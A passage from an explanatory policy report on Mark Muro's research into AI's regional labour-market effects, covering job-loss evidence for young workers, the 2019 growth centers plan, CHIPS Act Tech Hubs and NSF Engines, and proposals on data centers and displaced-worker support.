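Muro and colleagues warn that their finding is only a correlation. Cities contain many office workers and many Democrats, and education helps to explain both. County figures also can't show how the exposed workers voted. Muro and colleagues suggest that Democratic areas could become centres of anger about AI, and compare this with the economist Jed Kolko's observations about industrial automation a decade earlier. But they also cite research in which AI adoption creates jobs, attracts educated workers and helps Democrats, which would make these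 places politically content.

### Does exposure lead to job losses?

The best-known evidence that AI exposure might reduce employment comes from the payroll company ADP's records of millions of workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of AI destroying jobs across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

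Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations after November 2022 and rose by about 10% in the others, a relative gap of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap reflects growth in the other occupations. Companies seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

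Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and account for higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Other studies disagree about hiring. In Texas, the Dallas Fed found that the more exposed firms had cut their job advertisements by 8% to 9% by early 2026. Nationally, Liu and Webber's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no fall in advertisements at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. The two results may be compatible because the Texas study classifies firms by the jobs they used to advertise, and the national study by whether they use AI. Firms that adopt AI early may also be growing, which would hide cuts in particular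 occupations.

Indiana, the most exposed state in the 2019 automation study, shows how hard it is to separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes. Job advertisements there have fallen since 2022 by 41% in occupations exposed to AI and by 35% in other occupations, according to InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?*. The fall in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT's release.

Almost all of this evidence compares occupations or firms, while Muro's maps compare places, for which there is little direct evidence. Indeed Hiring Lab found somewhat fewer job advertisements in highly exposed metro areas. San Francisco's fell 37% between February 2020 and October 2025, the most of any major city, while smaller places with many health care jobs did better, according to Axios' *San Francisco's job market slows amid tech layoffs* (2025). This fits the 2025 exposure map, but technology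 companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, as the Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti told Axios. A comparison that starts in 2020 can't separate the correction of that overhiring from the effects of AI.

So high exposure is a reasonable guide to where new graduates might struggle to find office work, but it remains largely untested as a forecast of which cities will lose jobs. In a 2026 review of the research, Brookings itself called the evidence inconclusive and noted that exposed clerical jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country. That makes concentrated local damage like that caused by Chinese imports less likely, at least for clerks.

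### Would AI narrow the gap between regions?

Muro mostly expects poorer regions to fall further behind rich cities, though they might catch up if AI does the most damage in those cities. In the February 2025 paper, Muro, Methkupally and Kinder wrote that exposed cities would both gain the most and suffer the worst displacement, while less exposed places would miss the largest gains. They called for strong efforts to limit the disparities as some places pulled ahead. The paper does not estimate whether the leading cities will gain more than they lose.

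A rough calculation suggests that differences in exposure alone wouldn't change the gap much. It assumes that 43% of tasks are exposed in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. If AI made those tasks 20% more valuable and workers received the whole gain, wages would rise by 8.6% in San Jose and 6.2% in Las Vegas, so San Jose's wages would rise by a little over 2% relative to Las Vegas's. If AI instead made those tasks 20% less valuable, San Jose's relative wages would fall by about 2.5%. How quickly firms in each city adopt AI, and where AI companies' profits go, could easily matter more.

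History gives some support to Muro's expectation. The February 2025 paper describes the geography of AI as "exactly opposite" to that of earlier automation, but this is true only of fairly recent automation. Muro and colleagues found in January 2019 that New York, San Francisco and Washington were among the places most dependent on routine work in 1980, because they had so many clerks. Routine occupations made up about the same share of jobs there as in Detroit (37.7%). Computers then took over much of that work everywhere, but the three office cities pulled far ahead of the rest of the country, while Detroit did not. In those three cities, the share of workers without a college education who held low-paid service jobs rose by more than 12 percentage points.

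AI could have a similar effect. If firms in San Jose keep their senior engineers and hire fewer beginners, average pay in the city will rise and the regional gap will look wider, even as graduates from Toledo find it harder to get a first job there.

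## What should government do, and would it work?

Muro wants the federal government to concentrate money on a few promising metro areas until they can compete with the established technology hubs unaided. The 2019 growth centers report describes the idea in most detail. Congress has since created two similar but much smaller programmes, which Muro now wants to use for AI.

### Why not leave it to the market?

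A gap between regions doesn't by itself justify government action. If technology firms are most productive in San Francisco, persuading them to go elsewhere could make the country poorer. Atkinson and colleagues reply that crowding harms people other than the firms that add to it. A company that hires 500 engineers in San Jose pays their salaries, but other residents face higher rents and slower traffic. The median home in San Jose was worth $957,700 in 2017, compared with $165,500 in Cincinnati.

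The places those engineers leave also lose people who teach their colleagues, start companies and pay taxes. Atkinson and colleagues cite the economists Pablo Fajgelbaum and Cecile Gaubert, who conclude that educated Americans are too concentrated and that subsidies could keep more of them where they are scarce. The 2019 report's own migration figures are weaker evidence of a drain. Among people who moved from another state to the 20 leading metro areas, 56% had a degree, compared with 36% of those who moved to the bottom three-quarters of metro areas. But in both groups the newcomers were better educated than the existing residents, and the figures don't count the people who left.

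The third cost is the investment that goes abroad when a hub becomes too expensive. A new hub in Kansas City would add to national output if it attracted work that would otherwise go abroad, but might add little if it took work from Denver. As evidence, Atkinson and colleagues offer only a comparison of living costs and a remark by one Silicon Valley investor. The remark can't show how much work a new American hub would keep in the country.

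They also point out that output per worker is $109,443 in the 20 leading areas and $82,243 elsewhere, and suggest that the country is losing output as a result. Their fitted line implies that a metro area with twice as many innovation jobs has about 3.5% higher output per worker. This is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because productive cities attract innovative firms.

### The growth centers plan

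The plan asks Congress to support eight to ten metro areas for ten years, mainly with research money. To decide how much, Atkinson and colleagues looked at federal research funding in 2017. The Bay Area received $3.3 billion and Boston $2.9 billion, while Pittsburgh received $1.3 billion and St. Louis $800 million. They set a target of $2 billion a year for each growth center and assumed that a typical one starts at $750 million, which leaves a gap of $1.25 billion.

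Universities can't absorb that much at once, so the government would fill 10% of the gap in the first year, 20% in the second and all of it in the tenth. The total for each metro area is:

$1.25 billion × (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0) = $1.25 billion × 5.5 = $6.875 billion

Ten areas would therefore need almost $70 billion over ten years. The report's summary lists the funding for each area as "up to $700 million a year", but that is roughly the average. Each area's annual funding would start at $125 million and reach $1.25 billion in the tenth year, after which the programme ends. Universities that had hired researchers over the decade would then have to find another way to pay them.

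The whole plan would cost about $100 billion. Besides research, it includes tax breaks for investors and young companies, business finance, transport, training and help with city-centre redevelopment. Congress would also reserve 10,000 extra visas a year for skilled foreign workers in the chosen areas.

Atkinson and colleagues want to concentrate the money because they see a coordination problem. Amazon received bids from 238 places for its second headquarters and initially chose New York and Washington. A smaller city would have been cheaper, but Amazon might have been the only large technology employer there and struggled to recruit. If every company reasons this way, none will be the first to move to a smaller city. Federal backing would signal that others were coming, and the plan would change competition law so that companies could agree to invest in the same growth centers.

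An independent panel would choose the winners. Applicants would generally need at least 500,000 people, a well-educated workforce, strong university research and a location at least 100 miles from an existing superstar metro area. Atkinson and colleagues found 35 plausible candidates in 19 states, with Madison, Minneapolis and Albany at the top. Their index averages several measures, so a strength in one can hide a serious weakness in another. Des Moines makes the list even though the data show no university research spending on science and technology there, and such research is essential under the plan.

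### Would spreading technology out make the country poorer?

Many economists expect a trade-off between regional fairness and national growth. The best evidence for it comes from Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), which follows inventors through decades of American patents. Moretti found that inventors produce more patents after moving to a city with more people in their field. Doubling the size of a cluster raises each inventor's output by roughly 5%. If every city had the same number of inventors in each field, the country would produce about 11% fewer patents.

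The growth centers plan is much less drastic than scattering inventors evenly. It would add research money in ten places, and its supporters could use Moretti's results to argue for building a few large clusters instead of many small ones. But some of the scientists Madison hired would otherwise have worked in Boston, where Moretti's estimates suggest they would have produced more.

Atkinson and colleagues answer that growth probably rises with regional inequality up to a point and then falls, so too much concentration is as harmful as too little. This is plausible, but they don't show that the United States has passed that point.

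The Tennessee Valley Authority, which began bringing dams, electricity and roads to a poor part of the South in the 1930s, is one of the few big regional investments whose effects can be traced over many decades. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Patrick Kline and Moretti (2014) compared the region with places where Congress had considered similar authorities but never approved them. They found that the gains in farm employment disappeared after the subsidies ended, while manufacturing employment kept growing.

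That supports Muro's claim that temporary help can start growth that later sustains itself, but it gives less support to the claim that a new cluster makes the whole country richer. Kline and Moretti estimated that the authority's infrastructure raised national productivity enough to justify its cost, but that losses elsewhere offset the further gains from firms clustering in the valley. By this reasoning, the growth centers would have to justify their $100 billion cost mainly through the value of their research, unless they kept work from going abroad. The comparison with factories is also imperfect, since a dam keeps running after federal money stops, unlike research that depends on grants.

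### Can government choose the right places?

Sceptics such as the investor Marc Andreessen argue that governments can't create technology clusters because public money alone doesn't attract people. Atkinson and colleagues agree that a cluster can almost never start from nothing, which is why their plan excludes places without existing strengths. But they add that the federal government helped to build most of the famous hubs. The military spent heavily on electronics in Boston during and after the Second World War, and defence contracts helped Silicon Valley even more. President Kennedy's administration put a federal health research institute in North Carolina's Research Triangle, which reassured companies thinking of moving there.

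These examples are all successes, so they show that federal money can help but not how often it does. Albuquerque has a large federal weapons laboratory, Sandia, but the 2019 report lists it among the cities that lost more than a fifth of their innovation jobs between 2005 and 2017. Most of the successful investments were also meant to win wars or advance science, so they are weak evidence of whether officials can pick a future hub on purpose.

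Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts fell short. In the 1960s the Appalachian Regional Commission adopted a similar "growth pole" strategy, but it spent heavily on highways and chose places too small and isolated to grow much. Politicians usually preferred to give every district something. Federal spending on community and regional development, excluding disaster relief, also fell from 0.38% of GDP in 1978 to 0.05% in 2016. The report cites a review by David Neumark and Helen Simpson that found no clear evidence that enterprise zones, which offer tax breaks in poor areas, consistently create jobs. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that past programmes were too small and spread across too many places. They may be right, but that also means nobody has tested a large, concentrated programme.

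Choosing strong candidates would also make it hard to know how much of their later growth government funding had caused. Madison, for example, was gaining a larger share of the country's innovation jobs even while the coastal hubs boomed, so it might have kept growing without the money.

### What about the poorest places, and the people in them?

The plan offers little direct help to the most distressed towns. Atkinson and colleagues accept this and say that such places need other help, but they also expect growth to spread outwards through suppliers and commuters, as it did from Boston to Worcester. By their own theory, though, a booming Columbus could drain talent from the smaller towns around it, just as San Francisco drains it from Ohio.

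Research that the plan cites in its support favours directing help to poorer places. Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018), in *Jobs for the Heartland*, found that extra demand for labour raises employment most where many people are out of work. They favoured subsidising employment there, which is quite different from funding laboratories in well-educated cities. Timothy Bartik's *Using Place-Based Jobs Policies to Help Distressed Communities* (2020) also argues for directing job creation to distressed places, and finds that services such as training and advice for small manufacturers create jobs more cheaply than tax breaks do. The growth centers plan includes some such services and some tax breaks.

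The housing economists would rather help people move, by loosening building rules in expensive cities and assisting with relocation. Atkinson and colleagues fear this would drain the interior further. They also reply that hills and water limit building in places like San Francisco, and that a shop assistant from Montgomery, Alabama, wouldn't become more productive simply by moving to Boston. But elsewhere in their report they say that workers without degrees earn more when they live near technology jobs. The shop assistant may therefore gain from the move even if she does the same work, provided higher rent doesn't take the whole increase.

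A government can do both. Looser housing rules would help people who want to leave Montgomery, and investment in Birmingham might help those who would rather stay in Alabama.

### What Congress built

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised two programmes based on a similar idea. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a Commerce Department agency, runs the Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs programme, usually called Tech Hubs. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, runs the Regional Innovation Engines, launched before the act passed.

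Muro's influence on the law is unclear. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson made a similar case in *Jump-Starting America*, also published in 2019. Brookings' *With new funding, NSF's Regional Innovation Engines are attempting to expand emerging clusters* cites both their book and Muro's 2019 work when discussing the costs of concentration, but credits neither with the law.

Congress authorised $10 billion for Tech Hubs over five years, but an authorisation only permits later spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EDA* (2026), Congress appropriated $623 million for the programme between fiscal years 2023 and 2026, about 6% of the authorised sum. The programme could also receive up to $500 million from a government auction of radio frequencies. EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)* puts the total at more than $800 million, which probably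 includes money borrowed against that auction.

EDA named 31 hubs in October 2023 and gave 12 of them $504 million the following July. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it announced awards to six more. Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, called the process "rushed, opaque, and unfair" because officials had used old applications and hadn't told the hubs that a competition was under way. The Commerce Department ordered a new competition with more emphasis on national security.

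In July 2026, EDA said it intended to award $169 million to six hubs. EDA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) lists projects in nuclear energy, quantum technology, critical minerals, forest products and two kinds of drug manufacturing. One of the drug projects uses AI, but none of the six is mainly about AI.

The Trump administration has kept the Tech Hubs programme while trying to abolish EDA, the agency that runs it. The White House asked Congress to close EDA in its budgets for both 2026 and 2027. Congress refused for 2026 and gave Tech Hubs $41 million, and a House committee has proposed the same amount for 2027. EDA's staff has fallen from 324 in 2023 to 190 in June 2026.

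The Engines are in a stronger position. Each team starts with $15 million over two years and can receive up to $160 million over ten if it meets its targets. Nine of the ten original Engines remain, and Brookings reports that eight of them are set to receive another $45 million each over three years. In July 2026 NSF added 12 Engines in 20 states, working on subjects that range from seafood in New England to critical minerals in Alaska.

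Even so, both programmes are tiny beside the 2019 plan:

| Programme | Places | Funding for each place | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth centers plan, research only | 8 to 10 | $6.9 billion over 10 years | $687 million |
| First Engines to win extensions | 8 | $60 million over 5 years | $12 million |
| First funded Tech Hubs | 12 | $42 million over up to 5 years | At least $8 million |

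With the 2026 awards, 18 hubs and 21 Engines have won substantial funding. Congress has come closer to giving "a little for everybody", which Atkinson and colleagues had warned against, than to funding their short list. Muro could fairly say that the country never tried the plan if these regions fail to catch up with Boston, but the case for spending $7 billion on each would look weaker if some of them thrive.

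It is too early to know which will happen. NSF says its first $135 million attracted more than $2 billion in matching commitments from companies, charities and local governments. But not all of those commitments may become investments, and some of the money might have come anyway. Brookings says the long-term results aren't visible yet. Brookings, a long-standing supporter of the idea, is now studying four Engines with money from NSF, the agency in charge. A convincing evaluation would compare winning regions with similar ones that narrowly lost, as Kline and Moretti did for the Tennessee Valley.

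### Adapting the plan to AI

In his March 2026 Senate testimony, Muro proposed a version of this programme for AI with five priorities: research, regional clusters, talent, infrastructure and security for workers. He gave no short list of cities and no overall price, and he said more about competition with China and optimism about AI than about left-behind places.

On research, Muro notes that federal spending on AI rose from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $3.32 billion in 2025. A national commission had recommended reaching $32 billion a year by 2026. About 60% of research funding goes to the top two tiers of metro areas on the 2025 map. Muro wants more funding for universities elsewhere, along with access to powerful computers through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme. The National Science Foundation is also setting up state and regional hubs to widen access to computing.

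This may be the easiest part of the programme to carry out, because a researcher in Mississippi can use a computer in Virginia remotely. But it may not build a local industry, since the university towns on Muro's 2021 map had plenty of research and relatively few AI companies.

Muro suggests building clusters through new Tech Hubs and Engines devoted entirely to AI, each based on an industry in which the region is already strong. He presents them as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, but a hospital or a factory can buy AI tools without a cluster nearby. A better argument is that clusters might bring some of the work of designing and adapting those tools to more places. They would also need to suit their regions, because the 2025 map shows that places have different problems. Some have good research but few start-ups, while others are middling at everything, and a single national grant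 competition could easily favour the first group.

The talent proposals range from visa reform for leading researchers to basic AI training for nearly all workers. Employers would help run regional training networks.

### Bargains over data centers

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, give regions something new to bargain with. Developers want quick approval, while many residents worry about electricity, water and secretive deals. Muro, drawing on a 2026 Brookings report he wrote with Daniel Goetzel and Shriya Methkupally, proposes that regions speed up approvals in exchange for shared computing, research partnerships and training from developers. The federal government could invest alongside developers, or put data centers, laboratories and start-ups together on federal land.

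A data center on its own needs few permanent staff, so a town may gain little from one beyond tax revenue unless it asks the developer for something more, such as a training center. But if neighboring states offer quick approval and ask for nothing, a town that makes such demands may lose the project. Federal rules, or a common position among states, would help.

Politicians have recently become less welcoming to data centers, which may give regions more bargaining power. Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, reports that the Republican governors of Utah and Texas are cracking down on data center development. Teale (2026), in *Governors take major actions on AI*, reports that Virginia's governor has tightened the state's standards. But shared computing for a university doesn't help a household with a higher electricity bill, so Muro's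 bargain would probably need to cover power and water too.

States may have to do much of this themselves if Congress keeps funding regional programmes at current levels. Brookings' *How new governors and legislators can ready their states for the AI transition*, published in November 2026, urges states to build their AI economies on skills, adoption by industry and physical infrastructure.

### Help for displaced workers

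Muro's fifth priority is support that workers would keep wherever they live. It includes rapid retraining, health insurance that doesn't depend on one employer, and wage insurance, which typically replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Muro also revives a proposal made with Joseph Parilla in 2017 for a "Universal Basic Adjustment Benefit", a temporary income for displaced workers while they train for new work.

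Temporary income and retraining could most help someone like a 58-year-old secretary with few savings. The income would let her look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one available, but retraining will be of limited use if her town has few other employers. Much depends on details the testimony doesn't specify, such as how long payments would last and who would qualify.

The benefit would help less with the apparent fall in hiring of young people. A graduate who never gets a first job, or a cashier who can't move into an office job, has not lost a job and so might receive nothing. Helping them would also take subsidies for hiring beginners, or paid apprenticeships.
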